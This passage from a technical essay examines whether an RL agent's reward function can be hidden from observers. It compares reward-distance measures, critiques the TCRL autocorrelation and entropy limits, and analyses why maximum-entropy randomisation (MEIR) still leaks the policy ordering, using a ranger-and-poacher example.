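where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. Mathematicians call such a measure a pseudometric, because two functions that aren't identical can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this as the reason for using one here.

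The following cases, all built on the patrol, show how the measures can disagree:

| True rewards | Recovered rewards | Largest error | Pearson | EPIC | Share of best return | Same optimal policies? | Same ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −2, 0, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 0, 10, 0 (with camp) | 2, 9, 0, −10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 or 0.44 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | Yes | No |
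| 1, 2.9, 3 | 1, 3, 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.04 | 97% | No | No |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.06 | −1 | 1 | 33% | No | No |

Entrywise distance is the worst measure of whether a reward function is hidden. In the table, the estimate with the smallest error reverses the whole ordering, the one with the next smallest error swaps the two best sites, and the one with the largest error gets the full ordering right. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it arbitrarily far without changing the ordering, while a very small reward function is close to its own negative, which reverses the ordering. This also limits the protection differential privacy can offer here, because its guarantees for reward functions usually apply to functions that are close entry by entry.

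In the fourth row, the poacher has learned that site 1 is poor and that the other two are rich and nearly equal, which is most of what there was to learn. The reward function still counts as hidden under the two levels, because the estimate fails both. Failing an exact test is weak evidence of secrecy, and the graded measures are more informative here.

Pearson correlation does not account for shaping, so the camp estimate scores close to zero. The return of the trained policy does not measure anything below the top of the ordering, as the third row shows. It can also be low because training failed, even if the observer's estimate was good. The finding that ten recorded runs were enough for IQ-Learn is based on this return, so it shows that the observer could find a nearly optimal policy, but not that they had the whole ordering.

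EPIC gives two values for the camp, depending on how the observer writes down the estimate. If the estimate has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, and the shaping formula holds for all of them, the distance is 0. If it has one entry per state and action, EPIC has to use that same number for moves that can't happen, and with uniform distributions the distance is 0.44. This penalty is partly justified. If a landslide turned the northern path into a loop back to the station, the recovered table would still assign 9 to walking it, and the poacher would wrongly expect the patrol to keep going that way. But 0.44 overstates how well the reward function is hidden from the poacher today. Chirra and colleagues define rewards on states and actions alone, so some of their EPIC distances may overstate the protection. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*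 (2022) raises the related problem that EPIC relies on a learned reward function's values outside its training data, where they are often inaccurate.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions also depends on which moves are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze with a reward function called Mirage, which was identical to the true one except for a larger reward near a false goal. With moves from random exploration, which seldom reached the false goal, the distance between the two was 0.017. With moves from a mixture of random and expert runs, it was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage earned about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

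Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC measures to be zero exactly when two reward functions share an ordering, so the camp estimate scores 0 however the observer writes it. One version replaces each reward with the average of $r - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$, where $V$ is the value of each state under a fixed policy, then rescales the results and takes the distance between them. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, its correlation with the return lost by optimising the wrong function was 0.86, against 0.78 for EPIC. The absolute distances were less reliable when estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, two equivalent reward functions came out 0.90 apart, though this was still closer than any pair that really differed.

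### Telling two secrets apart

Each of these measures scores one estimate from one method, so a poor score may only mean that the observer chose a poor method. For example, an estimate at the maximum EPIC distance of 1 ranks policies in exactly the reverse of their true order. An observer who learned that a defence had this effect could recover the true order by reversing the estimate's signs.

He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, use a standard that doesn't depend on the method. Take two candidate secrets, here two reward functions, and toss a fair coin to decide which one the agent has. An observer who knows both candidates and how the agent works sees the agent's behaviour and guesses. Let $P_0(v)$ and $P_1(v)$ be the probabilities of seeing $v$ under each candidate. The best strategy is to name whichever candidate makes $v$ more likely, and it succeeds with probability

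$$\tfrac12\sum_v \max\big(P_0(v),P_1(v)\big) = \tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV}), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_v |P_0(v)-P_1(v)|.$$

TV is the total variation distance. At 0 the observer can do no better than a random guess, and at 1 they are always right. He and colleagues also prove that no processing of the observations can increase this distance, so the limit applies to every possible IRL algorithm.

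Suppose the poacher watching the $\eta=2$ patrol knows that the rewards are either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. A single day gives a TV of 0.85, so the best guess is right 93% of the time. If the candidates are instead 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, which differ only in the sites the patrol seldom visits, the TV is 0.10 and the best guess is right 55% of the time, rising to 80% after ten days. A ten-day record was nearly useless for estimating site 1's reward because it usually contains no visit there, but it is quite good evidence about which of the two sites is richer.

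He and colleagues also show that TV grows no faster than the square root of the number of independent sessions observed. This bound can be loose. For these ten days, it allows a TV of 0.97, but the actual TV is 0.60.

Their own experiments are about language models that shop on a customer's behalf, where the secret is a private fact about the customer. An observer who saw what the store could see correctly picked the true fact out of two about 78% of the time. In episodes where an automated judge had found no disclosure, the observer was still right more than 60% of the time, because the models had hinted at the facts in general terms. A test for one kind of leak, such as a search for named facts or a run of a single IRL algorithm, can miss others.

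In the shopping task, the agent can do its job equally well whichever private fact is true, but a reward function defines the job itself. Suppose the daily rewards at three sites are either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. Each site's two possible rewards add up to 4, so a patrol that behaves identically under both candidates averages 2 a day across the two, no better than wandering at random. If the candidates are instead 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, the patrol can go to site 3 every day and earn the maximum of 3 under either, without revealing which of the other two sites is richer.

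## Limiting autocorrelation and entropy change in the reward sequence

A reward-side defence can restrict the rewards an agent collects without changing the reward function. Xu and colleagues took this approach in TCRL (temporal-coupled adversarial training for robust constrained reinforcement learning), a training method they presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS in 2026. TCRL trains an agent to earn reward within a safety limit while an attacker falsifies its sensor readings. During training, it estimates the worst safety cost the attacker could cause. Its reward-side defence limits how strongly the agent's successive rewards correlate and how fast their entropy changes.

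### Attacks that build up over time

TCRL defends against temporally coupled attacks, in which each falsified reading depends on the one before. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who shines a light into a self-driving car's camera and slowly raises the intensity. At first, the car's software makes small lane-detection errors. As the glare grows, the software misclassifies it as a lane marking, and the car keeps steering away until it enters the oncoming lane.

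The formal definition of these attacks is older than TCRL. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, let the attacker add a falsification $p_t$ to the true state at each step, under two limits:

$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon.$$

The first limit, $\epsilon$, caps the size of the falsification, and the second, $\bar\epsilon$, caps how much it can change in one step. The second limit can make things worse for the agent, even though it restricts the attacker. Liang and colleagues explain that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than pushes that alternate between left and right. A smaller set of options also makes a strong attack easier to find. In most of their experiments, $\bar\epsilon$ is a fifth of $\epsilon$. In their tests on simulated walking robots, an agent trained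 for the worst case by an earlier method tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks, which obey both limits. *Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* (2025) also trains agents to withstand attacks of this kind.

Xu and colleagues describe their attack as new and do not cite the 2023 paper, but their definition has the same form. What they add is an allowance that grows:

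$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|, \qquad \|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The larger the last falsification was, the more the next one may differ from it.

Because the allowance never shrinks, the coupling eventually disappears. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting allowance of 0.2, an attacker who pushes as hard as possible in one direction reaches falsifications of size 0.2, 0.42 and 0.68 in the first three steps and the maximum of 1 in the fourth. The allowance then grows by 0.1 a step and passes 2 at step 21. Two falsifications of size 1 or less can't differ by more than 2, so the attacker can now reverse direction completely from one step to the next. Liang and colleagues observe the same of their fixed limit, which has no effect if $\bar\epsilon$ exceeds $2\epsilon$.

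An appendix to the TCRL paper uses $\bar\epsilon_t$ differently, as the radius of a ball around the true state. Under that definition, the falsification itself could grow by a factor of $1+\alpha$ at every step. However, the paper describes its experiments as holding all attackers to the same fixed size.

### The attacker that the defence assumes

Xu and colleagues assume that a temporally coupled attacker uses the agent's past rewards to model its reward function, then uses the model to choose falsifications that lower the reward more and more. Their defence limits the correlation between rewards, which should make the reward function hard for the attacker to learn. It also limits changes in entropy, which should keep the rewards unpredictable and the agent's policy stable, even if the attacker manipulates the reward at some step.

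They cite a 2013 paper on car-following models, which describe how drivers respond to the car ahead, to support the assumption that attackers learn reward functions. The snooping attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues are better evidence. In these attacks, an eavesdropper trains a network to predict future reward. If the eavesdropper also sees actions, a second network can predict the next state for each action the agent might take. The eavesdropper then estimates the value of each predicted state and falsifies the agent's input only when those values differ widely, since a wrong action does the most harm then.

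So an attacker can learn something useful from rewards. But its network predicts future reward from the current state and uses past rewards only as training examples. TCRL limits the relation between one reward and the next, which this attacker does not use.

### The autocorrelation limit

Autocorrelation at lag $l$ is the correlation between each reward and the one $l$ steps earlier. Xu and colleagues write it as

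$$\phi(\tilde r_t, \tilde r_{t-l}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde r_t-\mu_t)(\tilde r_{t-l}-\mu_{t-l})\big]}{\sigma_t\,\sigma_{t-l}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each time, and the tilde marks rewards that the agent earns under attack. The value lies between −1 and 1. (The examples below take averages along one long run.) The defence combines the lags in a window of $w$ steps into a single score and keeps the score under a threshold:

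$$C_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{w^2}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big|\phi(\tilde r_t,\tilde r_{t-l})\big| \le \epsilon_{\text{corr}}.$$

Xu and colleagues print the same formula in the extended abstract that appears in the conference proceedings. The terms of the inner sum do not depend on $k$, so the double sum simply counts short lags more often than long ones. With a window of 5, it counts lag 1 five times, lag 2 four times, and so on down to lag 5, which it counts once. That makes 15 terms, each at most 1, divided by 25. The score therefore can't exceed 0.6, even if every reward is perfectly correlated with every other. In general the ceiling is

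$$\frac{1}{w^2}\cdot\frac{w(w+1)}{2} = \frac{w+1}{2w},$$

which falls towards 0.5 as the window gets longer. A threshold above the ceiling never binds, so anyone who reads $\epsilon_{\text{corr}}$ as an ordinary correlation and sets it to 0.7 has no defence at all. A threshold of 0.5 is also loose. If the correlation is 0.9 at lag 1 and fades geometrically (0.81 at lag 2, 0.73 at lag 3), the score for a window of 5 is 0.47.

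To train the agent, Xu and colleagues replace the score with a smoother quantity whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Big[\phi(\tilde r_t,\tilde r_{t-l})^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network and $\lambda$ is a weight. This is not quite the gradient of $C_{\text{corr}}$. It counts every lag once, and it squares the correlations instead of taking absolute values. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the sum and a correlation of 0.1 contributes only 0.01, so training works mainly on the strongest correlations. The parameters also affect rewards only through the agent's actions, and an implementation has to estimate that effect from sampled runs.

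### The entropy limit

The other limit concerns the spread of recent rewards. It divides the range between the lowest and highest reward into $N$ bins of equal width, then finds the share $p_i$ of the last $w$ rewards that fall into each bin. At each step the defence computes the entropy $H_t$ of these shares, just as for a policy's action probabilities, and requires that

$$C_{\text{ent}} = |H_t - H_{t-1}| \le \epsilon_{\text{ent}}.$$

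Suppose the ranger patrol earns 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 over five days. With a bin for each site, the shares for sites 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the entropy is 0.50. If the patrol goes to site 1 on the sixth day, the window becomes 3, 2, 3, 3, 1. The shares become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the entropy rises to 0.95. A limit of 0.3 on the change in entropy would rule this out. If the patrol had gone to site 3 again, the entropy would have stayed at 0.50.

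This threshold, too, has no effect above a certain value, because only one reward enters and one leaves when the window moves by a day, which limits how much the entropy can change. The largest change occurs when a different reward enters a window of identical ones. It is 0.50 for a window of 5 but only 0.06 for a window of 100, so a seemingly strict limit of 0.1 would have no effect with the longer window.

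Binning also complicates training because a small change in a reward usually leaves it in the same bin, so the entropy doesn't change. Xu and colleagues give a smooth substitute for the autocorrelation score but not for the entropy.

### The training objective

TCRL adds both limits to the safety limit with Lagrange multipliers, the same device that kept the patrol's risk at site 3 under control:

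$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda_{\text{cost}}\big(\underline V_c-\eta\big) - \lambda_{\text{corr}}\big(C_{\text{corr}}-\epsilon_{\text{corr}}\big) - \lambda_{\text{ent}}\big(C_{\text{ent}}-\epsilon_{\text{ent}}\big).$$

Here $\underline V_c$ is the estimated worst-case safety cost and $\eta$ is its limit. The multipliers set how much return the agent will give up to satisfy each constraint. If $\lambda_{\text{corr}}$ is 2, the agent will give up as much as 0.2 of its return to lower the autocorrelation score by 0.1. If $\epsilon_{\text{corr}}$ is above the ceiling, the agent can't exceed the limit, so $\lambda_{\text{corr}}$ falls to zero and the term drops out.

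In each round of training, the algorithm collects a run. For each state in the run, it works out which actions an attacker could induce by falsifying the reading, then updates a network that estimates how much harm the worst of these actions would do. Next, it computes $C_{\text{corr}}$ and $C_{\text{ent}}$ from the rewards and updates the policy on the combined objective.

Xu and colleagues build on an existing method that sets the multiplier by feedback control. The multiplier depends on the current violation, the accumulated past violations and how fast the violation is changing, which reduces the swings that ordinary Lagrangian training tends to produce. They spell out this rule only for the safety cost.

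### Forecasting the next reward

The TCRL experiments can't show how well the two reward limits hide the reward function, because the strongest attacker tested already has the agent's own value estimates. Removing the limits did lower the agent's reward under that attack in all four tasks, but the claim that they protect the reward function rests on Xu and colleagues' argument. The assessment below is based on an analysis of that argument and its formulas, not on experiments with TCRL.

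The argument is partly right, because low autocorrelation does make it harder to predict a reward linearly from an earlier one. If the correlation between the two rewards is $\phi$, the best linear forecast leaves a share $1-\phi^2$ of the variance unexplained. At a correlation of 0.9, that share is 19%, and the forecast is fairly good. If TCRL lowers the correlation to 0.2, the share rises to 96%, and the forecast is hardly better than guessing the average.

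But correlation measures only straight-line relationships. A standard counterexample is the logistic map, a rule that turns each number between 0 and 1 into the next:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t).$$

Starting from 0.2, the logistic map $x \to 4x(1-x)$ gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97 and so on. *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps* (Zanette and Samengo, 2024) proves that the autocorrelation of this sequence is zero at every nonzero lag, although each number completely determines the next. In the long run, $x$ and $1-x$ are equally common, and both lead to the same next value. Any given number is therefore as likely to follow a high value as a low one, so the correlation cancels.

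*Chaotic Logistic Map Forecast using Fuzzy Time Series* (2021) likewise finds no significant autocorrelation when the 4 in the formula is replaced by 3.999, and concludes that linear models forecast the sequence poorly. But an observer who plots each value against the previous one sees a parabola, so adding a squared term to the forecasting formula makes the one-step forecast exact. Forecasts many steps ahead are still difficult because small errors roughly double at each step.

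Real rewards are unlikely to follow the logistic map, but a patrol might well follow a weekly schedule. Suppose it visits a site worth 1 on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, and a site worth 0 on the other days. Its rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, repeated every week. The correlation is only −0.17 at each lag from 1 to 6. It is 1 at lag 7, but with a window of 7, that lag is just one of the 28 terms in the double sum. The autocorrelation score is therefore 0.11, even though anyone who has the schedule can predict every future reward.

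The entropy limit does not solve this problem, because it restricts only how fast the entropy changes, not its level. Any seven consecutive days of the weekly schedule contain four 1s and three 0s, so its entropy never changes. Entropy also stays constant if the reward is the same every day or strictly alternates between 0 and 1.

The table compares five sequences using a window of 7. With this window, the ceilings are 0.57 for the autocorrelation score and 0.41 for the change in entropy.

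| Rewards | Autocorrelation score | Largest entropy change | Forecast from earlier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every day | Undefined | 0 | Exact |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 0.57 | 0 | Exact |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 every week | 0.11 | 0 | Exact |
| Logistic map, sorted into two bins | 0 | 0.41 | Exact |
| 0 or 1 by coin toss | 0 | 0.41 | No better than a guess |

The score for a constant reward is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. A strict enough autocorrelation limit would rule out the alternating sequence. The weekly schedule meets both limits unless $\epsilon_{\text{corr}}$ is below 0.11.

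The coin toss is the only sequence in the table that an observer can't forecast, but it breaks the entropy limit on about a third of days when $\epsilon_{\text{ent}}$ is 0.05. By chance, a week of tosses sometimes contains six 1s and sometimes three, so the entropy of the window keeps changing. An agent in training could satisfy the limit by making its rewards more regular, but that would make them easier to predict.

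### Estimating the reward function

Even a perfect defence against forecasting the next reward would not stop an observer from learning the reward function, which is the larger problem. The softmax patrol with $\eta = 2$ chooses its site afresh each morning, so its rewards are independent from day to day and its autocorrelation score is zero. An observer who sees where the patrol goes and what reward it receives can still learn the reward function from one visit to each site.

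The result of such an observer's regression does not depend on the order of the data. Sorting a log of 1,000 days by site puts the 16 visits to site 1 first, then the 117 to site 2 and the 867 to site 3. The rewards then run 1, 1, 1 and so on up to 3, 3, 3, with an autocorrelation close to 1. Shuffling the log reduces the autocorrelation to about zero, but a regression using site and reward gives the same result. Training a neural network on the log would normally involve shuffling it.

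Low autocorrelation can even help the observer. Suppose the reward at site 3 depends on how many animals the patrol finds there, and herds tend to stay for a while, so that the count on one day has a correlation of 0.9 with the count on the next and the correlation fades geometrically. A poacher wants to know the site's average. When counts are correlated, each new one partly repeats what the last one showed. Zanette and Samengo give the general formula for the variance of a sum of correlated values. Applied to the average of $n$ counts, it is

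$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\phi_k\Big],$$

where $\phi_k$ is the correlation at lag $k$. For 1,000 daily counts the bracket comes to about 18.8, so the counts are worth only about 53 independent ones.

If the patrol instead visits site 3 every fifth day, the correlation between one visit and the next falls to 0.59. The poacher now has only 200 counts, but they carry about as much information as 52 independent ones. The poacher learns almost as much about site 3 as before, and on the other 800 days the patrol reveals something about the other sites. An agent that moves around to keep its rewards from correlating may produce this kind of log.

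An observer who uses IRL doesn't need to see the rewards, so the limits affect that observer only if they change the agent's behaviour. They might make IRL less accurate, because an agent that gives up reward to stay within the limits is no longer simply maximising reward plus entropy. Skalse and Abate show that an observer with the wrong model of how an agent chooses can lose the guarantee of recovering the right ordering. But the true reward function still drives most of the agent's choices, and no one has measured how much the limits would distort an observer's estimate.

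### Where correlation does help an attacker

The limits make more sense as a way to keep an agent stable under attack. If a temporally coupled attack lowers the reward a little further at each step, the rewards trend downward, which produces strong autocorrelation when measured along a single run. Training against autocorrelation could therefore favour policies whose rewards a growing attack can't steadily lower. The entropy limit also discourages policies whose rewards change as soon as an attack begins. If false reports send the patrol from site 3 to site 1, the entropy of a five-day window jumps from 0 to 0.50 on the first day. It returns to 0 once all five days show the lower reward, so the limit responds to the start of the attack but not to the lasting loss.

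The drawback is that useful behaviour often produces correlated rewards too. In two of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated ball or car earns reward for moving fast. Speed normally changes gradually, so one that keeps moving fast gets similar rewards from one moment to the next.

Weak correlation could also protect against an observer with an incomplete record. Suppose an eavesdropper sees every second reward. If the correlation between neighbouring rewards is 0.9 and decays geometrically, the eavesdropper can estimate each missing reward from the ones on either side, with a typical error of about a third of the rewards' standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.2, the typical error is 96% of the standard deviation, so the neighbouring rewards barely help. This benefit is narrow, since an eavesdropper who also sees states and actions can fit the reward function to the rewards it observed.

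*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that correlation across steps can help an attacker. In its setting, robots learn a shared policy through a central server. Each robot keeps its camera images private and sends the server only gradients, the lists of numbers that specify how the policy's parameters should change. A curious server then tries to reconstruct the images and actions from the gradients.

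The TRACE attack exploits the similarity between successive camera views. The simulated robot moves at most 0.25 metres or turns 15 degrees in a step, so most of the room stays in view. One network compresses each gradient, a second combines it with the earlier gradients and the images already reconstructed, and a third produces the new image and the action. The attacker trains these networks in advance on runs from similar tasks and must know the policy's structure and current parameters.

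Bhujel and colleagues measured image quality in decibels, on a scale where 10 more decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

| Steps in the sequence | Image quality (dB) | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.85 | 100.0% |
| 8 | 18.74 | 100.0% |
| 16 | 18.57 | 100.0% |
| 32 | 19.62 | 99.8% |
| 64 | 20.29 | 99.9% |

Going from one step to eight cut the average squared error to about a quarter. Some of this gain may come from the total number of images, which also differed between the comparisons. The full-sized version of TRACE scored about 2 decibels higher than the best earlier attack, which treats each gradient separately (18.77 against 16.79). Bhujel and colleagues also prove that earlier gradients can never make the best possible reconstruction worse. How much they help depends on how much information they contain about the current image that the current gradient lacks.

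For actions, however, a longer sequence did not help, because TRACE recovered every action from a single step. In the policy network's last layer, the gradient for the action taken has the opposite sign from the gradients for all the others, so the attacker can identify the action directly. Correlation helped only where each step gave imprecise information. An observer who sees states, actions and exact rewards already gets enough information from each step, so correlation does not help them.

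Bhujel and colleagues suggest future work on defences that disrupt the correlations between steps, an idea similar to TCRL. But TRACE uses correlations between camera views, and the attacker never sees the rewards. Making the rewards vary more from step to step would not necessarily help, since a robot that turns by 15 degrees still sees most of the same room.

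## Randomising actions

An observer who infers rewards from behaviour relies on the agent preferring some actions to others, so one defence is to weaken those preferences. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) shows how an agent can act as randomly as possible while still earning an acceptable reward. Its examples include airport security inspections and drones that watch over food convoys, where an attacker could learn a fixed schedule and avoid it.

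Chirra and colleagues call this method maximum entropy intentional randomisation (MEIR). It solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the discounted sum of the policy's entropy at each step and $E_{\min}$ is the reward floor, the least expected reward that the owner will accept. Suppose the park needs its ranger patrol to earn an average of 2.85 a day. The most random patrol that meets this floor is the softmax patrol with $\eta = 2$. With a floor of 2.13, it is the softmax patrol with $\eta = 0.2$, which visits sites 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies of about 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. With a floor of 2 or less, the patrol can choose uniformly at random.

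Paruchuri and colleagues expected this problem to be hard because they believed that entropy was neither a convex nor a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so they also developed two faster approximations. On ten random decision processes with 28 to 40 states, the exact method achieved only about 10% more entropy than the better approximation and took about seven times as long. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, later proved that entropy is strictly concave in these frequencies, known as the occupancy measure, so the problem has a single best solution. The proof that MEIR reveals the reward function starts from the same property.

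### Hiding the next action

Paruchuri and colleagues wanted to hide what the agent will do next. Their adversary already knows the policy, perhaps from espionage or long observation, and can tell what state the agent is in, so it only has to guess the outcome of a random draw. The best guess about tomorrow's site is right 87% of the time against the $\eta = 2$ patrol and 40% of the time against the $\eta = 0.2$ patrol, which is not much better than the 33% for a uniformly random patrol. Further watching can't improve these odds, because the patrol makes a fresh draw every morning.

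Paruchuri and colleagues measure this protection by counting the yes-or-no checks an adversary needs to find out which action the agent is taking. A poacher would check site 3 first, then site 2 if necessary. This takes 1.13 checks on average for the $\eta = 2$ patrol and 1.60 for the $\eta = 0.2$ patrol. In the random decision processes, the number of checks rose steadily with entropy.

Teams can randomise less than single agents because their members have to coordinate. In one test, two drones that could not communicate had to fire at the same region at the same moment to destroy a landmine. Single agents reached the highest possible entropy by giving up half of their maximum reward, but the drones did not.

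Chirra and colleagues describe MEIR as a method for keeping the reward function private, but that was not Paruchuri and colleagues' aim. They assume that the adversary knows the policy, which already gives the adversary the information needed to infer the reward function through IRL.

### Why the reward function leaks

Chirra and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the agent's exact occupancy measure and applies maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE-IRL) will recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function. This holds for any reward floor above what a uniformly random policy earns. Their proof has three steps.

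The first step replaces the floor with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. In terms of the occupancy measure $\rho$, the agent now maximises

$$\mathcal{H}(\rho) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[r] - E_{\min}\big).$$

Because the entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, the solution of this problem is the MEIR policy for some value $\lambda^*$. Once $\lambda^*$ is fixed, the constant $E_{\min}$ does not affect which policy is best, so the MEIR agent behaves exactly like one that maximises entropy plus the reward function $\lambda^* r$. If the floor is above the random policy's return, $\lambda^*$ is positive. For the patrol, $\lambda^*$ is the softmax weight $\eta$.

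The observer uses MCE-IRL to look for a reward function $\tilde r$ that would lead an entropy-maximising agent to behave like the real agent. Ho and Ermon prove that if the observer places no restrictions on $\tilde r$, an agent trained on it reproduces the observed occupancy measure exactly. Since each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, $\tilde r$ and $\lambda^* r$ must produce the same policy.

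For the last step, Chirra and colleagues use a theorem by Skalse and Abate, which implies that two such reward functions order all policies identically. A formula from Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows why. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the reward functions that produce a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

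$$\log \pi(a|s) + f(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,f(s'),$$

where $f$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Both $\tilde r$ and $\lambda^* r$ have this form and share the first term. They can differ only in $f$, and changing $f$ is a case of potential-based shaping. Dividing $\lambda^* r$ by $\lambda^*$ to get the true reward function is positive scaling. Neither change affects the ordering of policies.

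For the $\eta = 0.2$ patrol, the logarithms of the three frequencies are −1.31, −1.11 and −0.91. They are equally spaced, like the true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Lowering the floor shrinks both gaps but keeps them equal.

The proof does not cover a floor equal to the maximum possible return, which Chirra and colleagues include. At that floor, the patrol has to go to site 3 every day, and no finite $\lambda^*$ produces that policy. The poacher then learns only that site 3 is best. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour can leave the rest of the ordering undetermined in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions. With unlimited observation, a poacher can therefore learn more from a patrol that randomises than from one that doesn't.

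### Other ways to randomise

MEIR is especially exposed because it produces exactly the kind of agent that MCE-IRL assumes. Randomising in another way could hide more, even with less entropy, because an observer with the wrong model of how the agent chooses may not recover the correct ordering.

One of the approximations from 2006 mixes the best policy with a uniformly random one. To earn 2.13 a day, a patrol using this method would visit sites 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. Its entropy is 1.082, almost the same as the 1.085 that MEIR achieves with that floor. But it visits sites 1 and 2 equally often, so the poacher can never tell from its choices which of the two is worth more. However, site 3, the best site, stands out more clearly than under MEIR. The poacher could separate it from site 2 by two standard errors after about 160 days of watching, compared with about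 550 days under MEIR.

### Tests with unlimited observation

Chirra and colleagues tested the leak by giving MCE-IRL the agent's true occupancy measure. The table shows how closely the recovered rewards matched the true ones on average. A high correlation or a low EPIC distance means that the observer recovered the rewards accurately.

| Environment | Pearson correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
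| Random decision processes | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Network defence | 0.09 | 0.70 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and each safe cell has its own reward. Four Rooms is a grid divided by walls, where a cell's value depends mostly on its room. The first two rows fit the theorem well. The other rows seem to contradict it, and the EPIC distance for network defence is about the same as between two unrelated reward functions.

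The low scores are weak evidence that MEIR hides anything. If the theorem applies, the occupancy measure contains the whole ordering, so the low scores must come from the IRL algorithm or from how the researchers scored its output. For instance, both scoring measures can penalise harmless shaping. In the network task, the agent chooses the next configuration but not its level of protection, so an observer may be unable to learn how the reward depends on that level.

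Low floors also make the calculation sensitive to small errors. Skalse and Abate prove that when rewards are close to zero, even opposite reward functions can produce almost identical policies. A low floor has the same effect because it multiplies the rewards by a small $\lambda^*$, so an algorithm that stops slightly too early could return a badly wrong answer. An observer who knows the policy exactly could avoid this problem by taking logarithms and applying the formula from Belomestny and colleagues directly.

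### How long the secret lasts

Randomising does help against real observers, because they have limited data. The smaller the gaps between the patrol's frequencies, the longer the poacher has to watch to be sure the gaps are real. The table gives about how many days the poacher needs to separate sites 2 and 3 by two standard errors.

| Reward floor (daily average) | $\eta$ | Entropy | Days to separate sites 2 and 3 |
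|---|---|---|---|
| 2.85 | 2 | 0.441 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1 | 0.832 | 22 |
| 2.13 | 0.2 | 1.085 | 550 |
| 2.07 | 0.1 | 1.095 | 2,300 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 1.099 | Never |

At low floors, halving $\eta$ roughly quadruples the wait. It also halves the patrol's advantage over wandering at random, from 0.13 a day to 0.07 in the third and fourth rows. Entropy rises by less than 1% between those rows, so it is a poor measure of the delay.

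Two standard errors is also a strict test. After watching the $\eta = 0.2$ patrol for 90 days, a poacher who assumed that the more visited of sites 2 and 3 was the richer one would be right about 79% of the time. A poacher who knew that the rewards were either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1 would need only about 80 days to identify the right list 93% of the time, compared with one day for the $\eta = 2$ patrol.

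The wait can be much shorter where a single run contains many decisions. Chirra and colleagues gave IQ-Learn ten recorded runs from MEIR agents, and the rewards it recovered supported a nearly optimal policy even when the floor was very low. The same was true in network defence, although the rewards MCE-IRL recovered there had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true ones. An attacker can find a nearly optimal policy without recovering the whole ordering, and such a policy may be enough for one who wants to know which network configurations are strongest.

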